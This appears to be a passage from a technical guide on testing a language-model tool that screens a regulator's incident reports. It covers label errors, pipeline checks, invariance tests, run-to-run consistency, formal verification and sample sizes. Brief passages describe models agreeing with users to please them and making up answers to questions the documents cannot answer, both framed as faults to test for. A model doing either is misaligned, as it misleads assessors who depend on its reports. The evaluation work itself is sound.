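A senior Verizon litigator then decided the 1,487 documents on which the two teams disagreed, without knowing how the original attorneys had labelled them. The litigator sided with one team 796 times and the other 691 times, so neither team was much better than the other. Barnett and Godjevac, consultants at the software company Autonomy, also found low agreement among seven groups who reviewed the same set of legal documents, and no group was clearly the best.

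Numbers like these do not separate genuine differences of interpretation from mistakes. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, tried to separate the two using documents from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology. In 2009, law students and contract attorneys labelled about 49,000 documents for seven mock requests. The teams whose search systems were being tested appealed 2,976 of these labels to the senior lawyer who had defined what each request covered, and won 89% of the appeals.

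Grossman and Cormack reread a sample of the overturned labels. They judged that the senior lawyer was clearly right about nearly 90% of them and clearly wrong about roughly 5%, and found only about 5% arguable, though they had expected mostly borderline cases. One reviewer, for instance, had marked an email about spending the morning shredding as irrelevant to a request about destroying documents.

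On appeal, the senior lawyers also overturned labels for the rare class far more often, reversing 29% of all the "relevant" labels but less than 3% of the "not relevant" ones. These rates don't represent ordinary legal review, because TREC deliberately sampled contested documents and nobody appealed an error that suited every team. The pattern still resembles the regulator's example, where a low error rate among harmless reports puts enough of them in the small group labelled serious to make that group less reliable.

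The adjudicators were not fully reliable either. Grossman, who had been the senior lawyer for one of the requests, later reread ten documents on which Cormack had doubted her decision. Without seeing her earlier answers, she reversed herself on three and called two more arguable.

Disagreement between judges does less harm when the aim is only to rank tools. Parry and colleagues had new judges relabel a TREC collection from 2019, and their kappa with the original judges was only about 0.3, even after the four grades of relevance had been reduced to two. Yet the search systems stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 (1 means identical), although a few systems fell noticeably. Slides from NIST, the US standards institute behind TREC, also report that changing the assessor almost never changes which system wins but does change the absolute score. A regulator choosing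 between two suppliers can therefore tolerate rougher labels than one that has set a minimum recall of 85%.

### Errors in published test sets

Well-known test sets also contain labeling errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten popular sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that looked wrong, and five online workers judged each flagged item, or a sample of them in the largest sets. The workers confirmed about half of the flags. The average error rate was at least 3.3% across the ten sets, and the rates in the three text sets ranged from 1.1% to 3.9%. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm had passed. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) reported error rates between 6% and 21% in the language datasets it examined.

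Label error rates of a few per cent mattered little when tools made far more errors than that. As tools improve, more of their apparent mistakes turn out to be mistakes in the reference answers. Philippov and colleagues used language models to flag 363 suspicious labels in a 4,917-item test that an earlier team had already corrected by hand. Three lexicographers then reviewed each item independently. Under a rule fixed in advance, any answer that two of them shared became the label. This process changed 211 labels and removed 56 items with no usable answer. The best models now score about 95% on the corrected test, so label errors on that scale are nearly as common as the models' own errors.

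MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate clinical risk scores from a patient's notes. Its creators used GPT-4 to extract the facts behind the reference answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 27% of the test labels are probably wrong or are for scores that nobody could calculate from the notes. Physicians worked out 50 disputed cases, mostly without seeing the original or corrected labels, and agreed with only 20% of the original ones. Only one physician reviewed each case, and the 50 were among the most disputed, so the 20% doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole set. Leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original labels than against the corrected ones.

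In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of answering questions from hospital records, an emergency physician rated only 44% of the audited reference answers fully correct. Some of the errors came from reading "history of" a disease to mean that the patient had recovered. One physician's ratings are weak evidence for an exact rate, but any reviewer with medical training could have caught the "history of" error in a pilot.

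Faulty reference answers sometimes do less damage. *From Small to Large* (2026) used a language model to audit the answers to 612 medical exam questions, and the model flagged 125 answers as faulty. Removing those questions raised the score of each of the twelve models tested by two or three points and barely changed their ranking. Clinicians had not yet reviewed the flagged questions.

### One answer or several

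Testers who adjudicate assume that each document has one right label. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes this assumption as long dominant in machine learning, but some researchers think it does harm. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, whom Klie and colleagues cite, argued that disagreement is inherent in natural language. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to treating all variation between labels as noise to minimise, because people can differ over a text that has several plausible readings. On this view, testers should keep every reviewer's label. If seven people out of ten find a message threatening, the reference answer is that 70% do, and a tool that reports certainty either way is overconfident.

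Both sides are right about some documents, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) explains why. Reviewers may differ because they believe different labels are right, or because they express the same belief inconsistently. The second kind of variation is error and isn't worth keeping in the distribution. One way to tell the two apart is to have reviewers label the same documents again some weeks later. A reviewer with a different but defensible view should give the same answer twice, while one who was merely tired often won't.

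For legal relevance, Grossman and Cormack's findings favour a single answer, since so few of the overturned labels were arguable. A single answer also suits the regulator's screening task, because the regulator has the authority to define "serious" and an assessor must either read a report or leave it unread. Extracting a date or a dose from a document calls for a single answer too. A distribution is more useful when the question is how people understand a text, such as whether they find a post hateful or how angry they find the letters to a ministry. An adjudicator's answer to such a question would be only one more opinion. A distribution needs more reviewers, however, since two labels give very little information about how opinion divides.

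Experts sometimes disagree because the categories are too fine. Philippov and colleagues found that even three lexicographers all chose the same meaning for only 124 of the 363 flagged items. When the researchers merged closely related meanings, both expert agreement and model accuracy rose. If a regulator's reviewers cannot agree on a five-point severity scale, a two-point scale may be enough.

A team can use more than one approach. Philippov and colleagues publish a single label for scoring alongside each lexicographer's own choice, and *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) evaluates models separately on items where people agreed and items where they did not. The regulator could likewise separate its 200 missed reports by whether reviewers agreed, since missing 200 that every reviewer called serious would be much worse than missing 200 that had divided them. It must decide before the test how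 disputed reports will count towards the pass criterion, because leaving them out afterwards would make the test easier and the supplier would have an incentive to suggest it.

### When the truth arrives late or never

Adjudication works only if someone can establish the answer from the available evidence, which is often impossible in intelligence analysis. An analyst may need months to find out whether a group is preparing an attack, and may never learn whether an informant was lying.

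If the correct answer will only become known later, the agency can store the tool's answers with their dates and score them then. Known outcomes are a biased sample, though, because investigators study attacks that happened far more closely than abandoned plans. A correct warning may also look like a false alarm if the police act on it and prevent the attack. Anyone who labels the old documents should see only what was available at the time and should not know what happened next, since warning signs are easy to find in hindsight.

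When the agency may never learn what happened, it can test the tool on a narrower question that the documents answer. Reviewers can agree on whether a cable reports that a brigade left its barracks, even if nobody knows whether the brigade moved. Doing well on such questions shows that a tool reads cables accurately, which is useful, but not that it can judge what happened. To test that judgement, the agency can compare it with the judgements of several analysts, as long as it reports the result as agreement rather than accuracy. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires human analysts to describe uncertainty, and a tool that expresses no doubt when the analysts are evenly divided fails to do so.

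Unsettled cases should stay on record. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test for language models. It passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and kept the other 689 in a separate "uncertain" set, noting for each one the source of the doubt and the expertise that might resolve it. The right specialist could probably settle many of those questions, but not whether an informant is honest. An intelligence agency could still keep the same kind of record. If it discarded unsettled cases, it would be testing the tool only on questions with known answers, which are probably not the ones where its analysts most need help.

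## Verifying the tool as built

With reference answers, the regulator can score the whole tool, but a poor score does not show which part failed. If the tool misses a serious report, the model may have misclassified it, or the scanner may have skipped the page describing the injury. By checking each part separately, the team can find the skipped page before spending time rewording the prompt.

Developers of language software have often relied on scores alone. In 2013 *Text Mining for Translational Bioinformatics* accepted scores from a large collection of documents as an overall estimate of performance, but not as quality assurance, because they show poorly what the software does well and badly. The chapter recommended structured test suites designed with a linguist's advice. It also argued that such software can be health-critical and deserves the strictest standards of testing. Standard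 books on software testing didn't cover the special requirements of language software at the time.

### Following a report through the pipeline

The first part to check is text extraction. Optical character recognition, which converts a picture of a page into text, can turn a faint "10 bar" into "1.0 bar" or lose the "not" in "did not hold". The regulator can type out a hundred difficult pages by hand and compare them with the extracted text. The team should count errors in numbers, units and negations separately, because the overall share of wrong characters mixes errors that reverse the meaning, such as a lost "not", with errors that rarely matter, such as a wrong letter in "scaffolding".

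Whole pages and attachments can also disappear. To find out which ones, testers can add a different nonsense word to every page and attachment of some test reports, then check which words are missing from the text that reaches the model.

Testers can use the same words to check whether the tool processes all of a long report. A language model accepts only a limited amount of text at once, and the software around it may cut a report to fit without recording an error. Even when all the text arrives, the model may miss some of it. Testers should insert one plainly serious paragraph at the start, middle and end of reports of increasing length. If the tool flags the paragraph elsewhere but not on page 40, the logged input will show whether the software cut the page or the model missed it.

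To test retrieval, the team can write perhaps fifty queries for which it knows the correct passage and count how often the tool returns it. At the regulator, the most worrying fault is last year's definition of "serious" left in the index beside the current one. The tool would sometimes apply the old definition, and its answers would still look reasonable.

The team must also confirm that the live tool uses the prompt and model it approved. Suppliers may offer a model under a general name that they later point to a newer version, so the configuration should name an exact version wherever possible. Software can check the prompt by computing a short code from the approved text and comparing it with the code for the live text, because changing even one character gives a different code.

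Faults in the code that reads the model's answers can leave a report unflagged with no sign of an error. The model might return "SERIOUS", "NOT SERIOUS", nothing at all, half a sentence or a refusal to discuss a graphic injury. If the code flags only an exact "SERIOUS", it will file every other report as harmless, including those the model refused to assess. Refusals may be most common for the most gruesome incidents. Testers can give this code every kind of malformed answer without running the model. The regulator already sends illegible reports to an assessor, and reports without a usable answer should go to one too.

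The logs should record the text the model received, the retrieved passages, the prompt, the model version, the raw answer and the resulting flag. A good test is whether someone can explain twenty past decisions from the logs alone. The logs can also be used to check for lost reports. If 100,000 reports arrive but the flagged, unflagged and declined reports add up to 99,940, sixty are missing.

### Tests that need no reference answers

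Each of these checks has an obvious right answer. For example, if sixty pages go in, sixty pages should come out. Most new incident reports don't come with a right answer. Software testers call the source of the right answer a test oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. The regulator's reference answers solve this problem for the reports in the test set, but nobody has answers for the reports that will arrive next week.

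Behavioural tests avoid the problem by using texts whose right answer follows from how the tester wrote or changed them. Ribeiro and colleagues brought them into wide use in NLP in 2020 with a method called CheckList. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes CheckList as dividing the possible inputs by language phenomenon and by type of test. There are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple case that any acceptable tool must get right. An invariance test changes something irrelevant and checks that the answer stays the same. A directional test changes something relevant and checks that the answer does not move the wrong way.

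| Type of test | Test for the incident-report tool | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The crane dropped a beam on the walkway. Nobody was hurt." | A flag, because the beam could easily have killed someone |
| Minimum functionality | "The crane did not drop the beam. The crew lowered it as planned." | No flag |
| Invariance | Change "Model A40 press" to "Model B12 press" throughout a report | The same answer as before |
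| Directional | Add "An ambulance took the operator away with a crushed hand" to a report of a jammed press | A flagged report keeps its flag, and any probability the tool gives does not fall |

Both crane tests involve negation, but they catch different shortcuts. A tool that relies on the phrase "nobody was hurt" will overlook near misses, which the regulator's definition includes, while one that relies on the words "drop" and "beam" will flag ordinary work.

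Invariance and directional tests are examples of metamorphic testing, in which the tester knows how two outputs should be related without knowing the right answer for either. The regulator can therefore run them on real reports that nobody has labelled. A file that contains a serious report is serious whatever else is in it, so if testers appended a plainly serious account to 1,000 unlabelled reports, the tool should flag all 1,000. Testers can also calculate a minimum number of errors. If changing the device name alters the flag on 30 reports, the tool has made at least 30 mistakes, because both versions of each report should get the same flag and one of them did not get the right one.

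Passing these tests means much less than failing them. A tool that never flags anything passes every invariance test.

The tests can also be wrong, because a change that looks harmless may alter the right answer. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase "How long will I be contagious?", and one result was "How many years will I be contagious?" They didn't add negation to their medical queries, because a patient with "no pain when straightening knee" is in a different situation from one with pain. The device-name test has the same weakness. If the new name belongs to a hand stapler, the report may really have become less serious. Somebody should read a sample of the altered texts before treating the failures as the tool's errors.

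Xing and colleagues estimate that writing five to seven test templates (sentence patterns with blanks) by hand takes about an hour, and that those templates cover only one or two abilities. Their system, AutoTestForge, has a language model write the templates, fills in the blanks automatically, and then has several models vote on whether the template's label is right for each sentence. The resulting tests exposed errors at an average rate of 31% in sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative) and 35% in judging whether two texts mean the same. Xing and colleagues report an improvement of 10% to 20% over existing test tools and datasets.

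Those rates are weak evidence about ordinary documents, because the aim was to find sentences that cause trouble. The vote can also confirm a wrong label if most of the models make the same mistake. For high-stakes work, a language model is a good source of draft tests, but an assessor should decide the right answers.

Newer and larger models still fail invariance tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, run as agents. The agents often coped well with technical failures, such as a service timing out, but rewording a request without changing its meaning could make them fail or take different actions. The regulator should therefore run its invariance tests on the prompt as well as on the reports, because a colleague who tidies up the prompt's wording may change which reports the tool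 flags.

### What coverage can mean for a neural network

Barr and Klavans wanted tests to exercise the whole system. For ordinary code, testers can measure this as coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests have run, and closely examine any branch that no test reaches.

Code coverage is almost useless for testing the model itself, because a neural network puts nearly every input through the same lines of code, and a single report covers almost all of them. Some researchers have instead counted neurons, the small units whose values the network calculates. A test covers a neuron if it pushes the neuron's value above some threshold. But nobody has specified what each neuron is for, so it is unclear what an uncovered one would mean. A thousand varied recipes might activate more neurons than a thousand incident reports without testing whether the tool recognises a gas leak.

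Coverage of the specification is more useful. The regulator could list the language phenomena that matter in its reports, such as negation, hearsay, near misses and unfamiliar units, and write tests of each type for each phenomenon. In a grid of phenomena and test types, an empty cell would show a missing test. Xing and colleagues object that testing one ability at a time can make a model look better than it is, because real tasks need several at once. A tool might handle negation and hearsay separately but fail on "the foreman said nobody had checked the valve". Twelve phenomena form 66 pairs, which a small team could test, but 4,096 combinations of any size, too many to test by hand.

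The grid can reveal gaps only for items on the list, so if nobody at the regulator thinks of sarcasm, no empty cell will show that it is missing.

### Whether the tool gives the same answer twice

An invariance test assumes that if the answer changes, the change in the text caused it. This assumption fails if the tool sometimes gives different answers to the same text.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score, so identical input should give identical output.

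In practice, the scores can vary slightly. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. A machine that kept four significant digits would get 1,000 if it added 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, because it would round off each 0.4 in turn. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 1,001. The processors that run large models split long sums into parts, and how they split them can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When "serious" and "not serious" have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse the choice. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, one different word near the start can lead to a different conclusion.

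The same difficulty arises with networks far smaller than a language model. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, had to judge inputs very close to the boundary between two answers. Two programs could evaluate the same network on the same input and disagree, because they performed the operations differently or in a different order. The organisers fixed the software versions and the hardware to make their rulings reproducible, but acknowledged that any ruling on such inputs would still depend on the implementation. A regulator that buys access to a model over the internet usually can't control which software versions or hardware it runs on.

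To measure consistency, the team runs the same reports several times with the same settings and records every answer. The Princeton University researchers ran each task five times and found that agents often produced different outcomes under identical conditions. They point out that an average score doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different tasks in each run.

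That difference affects what the regulator can do about the misses. Suppose two tools both have 90% recall. One misses the same 200 serious reports in every run. The other has an independent 90% chance of flagging each serious report in each run.

| | Misses the same reports | Misses different reports |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Serious reports with the same answer in all five runs | 100% | 59% |
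| Serious reports missed by both of two runs | 200 | 20 |

The 59% is 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, the chance of five flags in a row or five misses in a row. If this tool's errors vary that much from run to run, the regulator could run it twice and have assessors read any report that either run flags, which would cut the misses from 200 to 20. But the false alarms may vary too. If each of the 98,000 harmless reports has the same small chance of a flag in each run, two runs would flag about 1,590 of them instead of 800. Together with the 1,980 serious reports flagged, that would give assessors about 3,570 reports to read, over their limit of 3,000.

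Running a tool again does not correct stable misses, but they are easier to investigate because the team can look for what the 200 reports have in common.

The team should measure consistency separately for serious reports. Most reports are plainly harmless and will get the same answer every time, so overall consistency, like overall accuracy, would look excellent even if answers on serious reports varied. Five runs will also often fail to reveal occasional changes. A report that the tool misses one time in twenty has a 77% chance of being flagged all five times. Because answers can change between runs, the regulator can't rely on rerunning an old report to find out what the tool answered last year, and has to keep the original answer in its logs.

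A tool with a better benchmark score is not necessarily more reliable. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, the Princeton researchers found a steady rise in accuracy but only a marginal improvement in overall reliability, a measure that combined consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failure. Most agents could not predict which tasks they would get wrong, so the regulator should be wary of a design that relies on the model alone to identify the reports it is too uncertain to handle. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks. They also tested agents that take many steps, so small differences can accumulate, whereas the incident-report tool gives one yes-or-no answer and may well be more consistent. Companies have released much stronger models since 2025. These findings don't show how consistent a particular tool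 is, but a buyer can measure that inexpensively by running the same few hundred reports through it five times.

### Proving that the answer cannot change

However many tests the team runs, it tries a finite number of texts. Formal verification instead aims to prove that a property holds for every input in some region, including inputs that nobody has tried. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human, which proposed laws would require it to answer truthfully. People can ask this in an almost unlimited number of ways. The proof has four steps:

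1. An embedding model converts the user's sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It should place sentences with similar meanings close together.
2. The team makes variations of the sentence, with typing errors, missing words or new phrasing, and converts those into vectors as well.
3. It draws a box around all of these points. For each position in the list of numbers, the box runs from the smallest value to the largest.
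4. A small neural network, the classifier, assigns a class to any vector. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same class to every point in the box.

The box contains infinitely many points, so the verifier works with ranges. Suppose a vector has two numbers, with *x* between 0.2 and 0.4 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.3, and the classifier calculates 2*x* − *y*. The result must be between 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the classifier outputs "asks about identity" whenever the result is above 0.05, it gives that output everywhere in the box. A verifier computes ranges like these for each layer of the network.

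The computed ranges can be wider than the true ones. For any value of *x*, *x* − *x* is 0, but a verifier that treats the two terms separately computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2. The excess width grows from layer to layer, so a fast verifier may return "unknown" for a box even when the classifier assigns the same label to every point in it.

A complete verifier can always determine whether a property holds, given enough time. Many networks use a neuron called a ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The verifier can split the problem into two cases, depending on whether a neuron's input is positive. Once it has done this for every neuron that matters, each case involves only linear arithmetic, which it can solve exactly. The number of cases can double with each extra neuron, so complete verification becomes very slow as networks grow.

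### The embedding gap

The people who rely on the proof care about sentences, but it covers points in the embedding space. Most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence, and nobody can turn a point back into text to see what the box contains. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap.

They measured its effect on questions about whether a chatbot is human and on medical queries. When they drew a tiny cube around each sentence, extending 0.005 in each direction, the verifier proved up to 99.6% of the cubes. These proofs had almost no practical value, because a cube might contain no sentence except the original. Cubes ten times as wide contained up to 48% of a large set of new variations, but the verifier could prove at most 5% of these wider cubes.

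Boxes drawn around a sentence's own variations were a better compromise. A complete verifier proved up to 67% of these boxes, depending on the kind of variation. The team checked two kinds of box for coverage, and they contained up to 48% and 29% of the new variations, respectively. Training the classifier on the hardest points in the boxes raised the share proved to as much as 83% for medical queries. Adding varied sentences to the training data instead lowered the share.

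Even in the best of these results, more than half of the new sentences were outside the boxes. Software had made those sentences by altering the originals, often only by adding a typing error or dropping a word. A sentence that describes the same thing in completely different words is probably even further outside. For the regulator, a box around "the worker fell from the scaffold" might cover "the worker fel from the scaffold" but not "he came off the third lift and landed on the slab".

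A box can also include sentences that don't belong in it. One user question in the study was "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. The proof establishes that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box, so if the box contains both sentences, the classifier is guaranteed to get Vicuna's version wrong. The people who choose the box have to make sure that the answer is correct for every sentence in it.

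### How far the proofs are from a large language model

Casadio and three colleagues turned this work into safeNLP, the language benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. It has two classifiers, one for each set of questions. Each takes a vector of 30 numbers and has 128 ReLU neurons, for a total of about 4,000 parameters. In the 2026 competition, verifiers had 20 seconds to reach a verdict on each of 1,080 boxes.

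The two best verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, settled all 1,080 boxes. As Ladner and colleagues report, the verifiers proved 418 and found a counterexample, a point that the classifier misclassifies, in each of the other 662. The classifiers therefore failed on 61% of the boxes, even though their developers had trained them to resist this kind of change. The embedding gap makes these failures hard to interpret too. There may be no sentence anywhere near a counterexample, so the 662 failures don't show that the classifier would misclassify 662 real questions.

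Finding counterexamples was much easier than finding proofs. A deliberately simple entrant, SuperSimple, also found all 662 counterexamples but proved only 161 of the other boxes. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT for 86 results on safeNLP that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and nnenum for 54. Anyone who relies on a proof should therefore check it with a second verifier.

A language model with ten billion parameters is 2.5 million times the size of a network with 4,000. The proofs also leave out the embedding model, which is much larger than the classifier and determines which sentences end up in the box. Some networks in the competition are far bigger, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for one of them, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those properties concerned a change to a single pixel. A network's design also affects how hard it is to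 verify. Language models are transformers, which are hard to verify because they contain more complicated operations than ReLU networks. For two small image transformers in the competition, with at most 76,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties, although another entrant, ACT, proved all 200.

Researchers have extended similar methods to actual language models, with weaker guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million. For GPT-2, it tests whether the next token stays the same when the input vector moves a small distance. The method certified 54% of the samples at one distance, but checks showed that some certificates at that setting were wrong. A larger safety margin eliminated the errors the checks had found and reduced the share of samples certified to 40%. A margin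 chosen this way gives less assurance than a strict proof. The certificates also cover only the next token, while the incident-report tool's model may write several hundred tokens before it reaches an answer.

Other methods work with word substitutions, which are closer to how people change sentences. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) calculates a limit on how far a model's output can move when someone replaces words. Earlier methods limited the slope, or how quickly the output changes with the input, but a model can still fail where the slope changes sharply. The new limit therefore has one term that grows in proportion to the change in the input and another that grows with its square. Training with both terms improved certified robust accuracy by up to 23.4% over earlier methods. This measure is the share of texts that a model provably still classifies correctly after any allowed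 substitution.

Randomised smoothing is a statistical alternative for models too large to analyse from the inside. The software makes many altered copies of a text, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, statistics can show that replacing up to a certain number of words would not change this combined answer, with a chance of error that Casadio and colleagues put at typically 0.01%. *CluCERT* (2025) applies the method to large language models, including ChatGPT-3.5, with 1,000 altered copies of each text. At that rate, the regulator would have to run its model 100 million times to screen 100,000 reports. The guarantee would cover only the combined answer, not the answer from a single run, and only replacements drawn from the method's lists of similar words.

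The regulator might get more from a small verified classifier alongside the language model. The designers of safeNLP suggest using verified networks as filters for larger systems. A filter could, for example, send an assessor any report that seems to mention a death, even if the language model doesn't flag it. The proof would apply only to wordings inside the boxes, so the regulator would still need to test the filter on real reports. The filter's false alarms would also count towards the 3,000 reports that assessors can read.

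## Choosing test cases and sample sizes

Checking each part of the tool can reveal faults, but the regulator can't learn from those checks what share of the serious reports the finished tool misses. To estimate that, the team has to run the whole tool on real reports that have reference answers. The estimate depends heavily on which reports the team chooses and how many.

### A random sample for the main estimate

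The main estimate of recall should come from a random sample, in which every report has the same chance of selection. People who pick "typical" reports by hand tend to leave out the strange ones. A keyword search for serious reports finds those with words such as "killed" or "explosion". The tool probably finds these reports easily too, so measured recall comes out too high.

Because serious reports are rare, a supplier may prefer to test on a set that is half serious and half harmless. Such a set can give a fair estimate of recall if its serious reports are representative, but its estimate of precision is misleading. The regulator's tool flags 90% of serious reports and about 0.8% of harmless ones, so its precision would be 99% on the half-and-half set but is 69% on the regulator's real reports. Anyone who planned staffing from the 99% figure would expect about 1,800 flags in 100,000 reports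 instead of 2,600.

The usual formulas for margins of error also assume that the tests are independent and interchangeable, as O'Brien (2025) points out in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*. O'Brien, a former US Army evaluator who now works for a defence contractor, advises testers to check that earlier prompts are not still in the model's context and influencing later answers. Tests that use real documents can also lack independence. If ten people report the same crane collapse, the tool will probably flag all ten reports or miss all ten, so they provide little more evidence than one.

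### How many reports the test needs

To estimate a recall of *p* with a margin of error of *m*, the regulator needs roughly 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*² serious reports, where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If *p* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.05, that is 138 reports. Harmless reports don't count towards this number, because recall depends only on the serious ones. At 2% prevalence, the regulator would have to label about 6,900 random reports to find 138 serious ones. At six minutes per report, that would take one reader 690 hours, and the second independent reader would need another 690.

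| Margin around 90% recall | Serious reports needed | Random reports needed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 1,750 |
| 5 points | 138 | 6,900 |
| 3 points | 384 | 19,200 |
| 2 points | 864 | 43,200 |

Suppliers and lawyers often quote a much smaller sample of about 385 random documents, which is enough to estimate a simple share of the collection, such as prevalence, to within 5 percentage points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes the practice of describing samples by this margin because it wrongly implies that the margin also applies to recall. A sample of 385 reports would contain about eight serious ones. If the tool found seven of them, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from 47% to nearly 100%.

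Even with 138 serious reports, a good tool can easily fail a regulator's pass criterion. If the criterion is 95% confidence that recall is at least 85%, the tool can miss at most 13 of the 138. A tool with a true recall of 90% would miss about 14 on average, so it would fail roughly half the time. With 300 serious reports, the same tool could miss up to 34 and would miss about 30 on average, which gives it about an 80% chance of passing. But finding 300 would mean labelling some 15,000 random reports. The regulator and the supplier should discuss this before the test, since both are worse off if a good tool fails a test that was too small.

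A tool that mishandles 1% of illegible scans still has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of correctly sending all 300 scans in a random sample to an assessor. A perfect score on that sample therefore supports only a failure rate below about 1%. When no test fails, three divided by the number of tests gives a quick upper limit on the failure rate. By that rule, showing that failures are rarer than one in a thousand takes 3,000 tests without a failure.

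### Small groups and other languages

A random sample contains few examples of a rare group. Members of the public wrote 100 of the 2,000 serious reports, so a sample with 138 serious reports would include only about seven of theirs. Seven reports are too few to check whether the system meets a separate minimum recall for this group. The regulator needs an extra random sample of reports from the public, large enough to contain perhaps another 50 serious ones.

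The team should calculate recall separately for serious reports from companies and from the public, then weight each figure by the group's share of all serious reports: 0.95 × 93.7% + 0.05 × 20% = 90%. Adding the extra reports to the main sample without weighting would understate recall, because the tool finds about 94% of serious reports from companies but 20% of those from the public. If the team pooled 131 serious reports from companies with 57 from the public, measured recall would be about 71% instead of the true 90%.

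Language is another reason to test groups separately. In *AI in Support of StratCom*, a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Barbu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) gave five language models news articles about damage to a Baltic gas pipeline. For 14 English articles and four Latvian ones, they counted how many of a human expert's topics each model also chose. In a separate task, they asked the models what sentiment an article implied about people, places and events, and judged whether each answer was correct. The sentiment figures below combine the counts for people, places and events.

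| Model | Expert's topics matched, English | Expert's topics matched, Latvian | Sentiment correct, English | Sentiment correct, Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 78 of 96 | 8 of 22 | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral Large | 76 of 96 | 15 of 22 | 95% | 71% |
| Mistral Nemo | 67 of 96 | 5 of 22 | 74% | 86% |
| GPT-4.0 | 66 of 96 | 12 of 22 | 86% | 94% |
| Gemini Pro | 66 of 96 | 13 of 22 | 72% | 88% |

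Llama and Mistral Large matched almost the same number of topics in English, but Mistral Large matched nearly twice as many as Llama in Latvian. On sentiment, Mistral Large ranked first in English and last in Latvian. A buyer who tested only in English would have missed both differences.

The study is too small to establish which model is best in Latvian. Even if the 22 topics were independent, the intervals would be 17% to 59% for Llama and 45% to 86% for Mistral Large. Topics from the same article are not independent. Only one person judged the Latvian sentiment answers, and companies have since released much better models. The sentiment score also covers only the answers a model gave. Mistral Large gave 314 in Latvian and GPT-4.0 gave 85, so GPT-4.0 had fewer chances to be wrong. Still, the results give the regulator good reason to keep sending reports in other languages straight to assessors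 until it has tested the tool on a proper sample in each language.

### Designed cases

Some weaknesses are so rare in ordinary reports that even a large random sample may not include them. The team has to write or select cases for these deliberately. O'Brien suggests listing the factors that could affect the result and the levels each can take. For example, the factor "scan quality" could have the levels "typed", "clean scan" and "poor scan". O'Brien's lists are for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, so they are most useful if the regulator also lets assessors question the tool about the reports.

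| Source of variation | Some of O'Brien's factors | A case for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Experience, expertise, time available | A new assessor with an hour to clear a backlog |
| Prompts | Jargon, typing errors, false assumptions, several instructions at once | "Why did the valve fail?", when the report describes a valve that held |
| Documents | File type, scan quality, tables, images | A report that mentions the injury only in a photo caption |
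| Collection | Missing topics, wrong information, distracting documents | A training exercise written up like a real accident |
| Answers | "No", "I don't know", answers that combine several documents | A question that takes two reports to answer |

Developers train models partly on people's ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with its user. O'Brien therefore recommends including enough questions whose correct answer is "no", questions that contain a false statement, questions with words such as "except", and questions whose answers are not in the documents. For example, an assessor might ask how old an injured worker was when no report gives an age, and the system should respond that the age is not in the reports.

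Leaving out unanswerable questions can hide a serious fault. Two tools might each answer 90 of 100 answerable questions correctly, but when given 50 unanswerable ones, the first makes up an answer every time and the second always replies "I don't know". Over all 150 questions, the first tool scores 60% and the second 93%. The test also needs answerable questions, because a tool that always replied "I don't know" would get every unanswerable one right.

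The number of combinations grows quickly. Five factors with three levels each make 243 combinations, and testing 20 cases of each would require 4,860 cases. O'Brien accepts that testers can't cover everything and advises them to prioritize by operating conditions, stakeholders' needs and available resources. The regulator could start with combinations that are both plausible and dangerous, such as a poor scan of a handwritten note attached to a typed report.

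The team should report the results of designed cases separately from the main estimate. A tool that fails 30% of deliberately difficult cases may fail very few ordinary ones, and the failure rate depends on how difficult the testers made the cases. These results mainly help the team find faults to fix and decide which reports should bypass the tool.

### Keeping test reports out of the tuning

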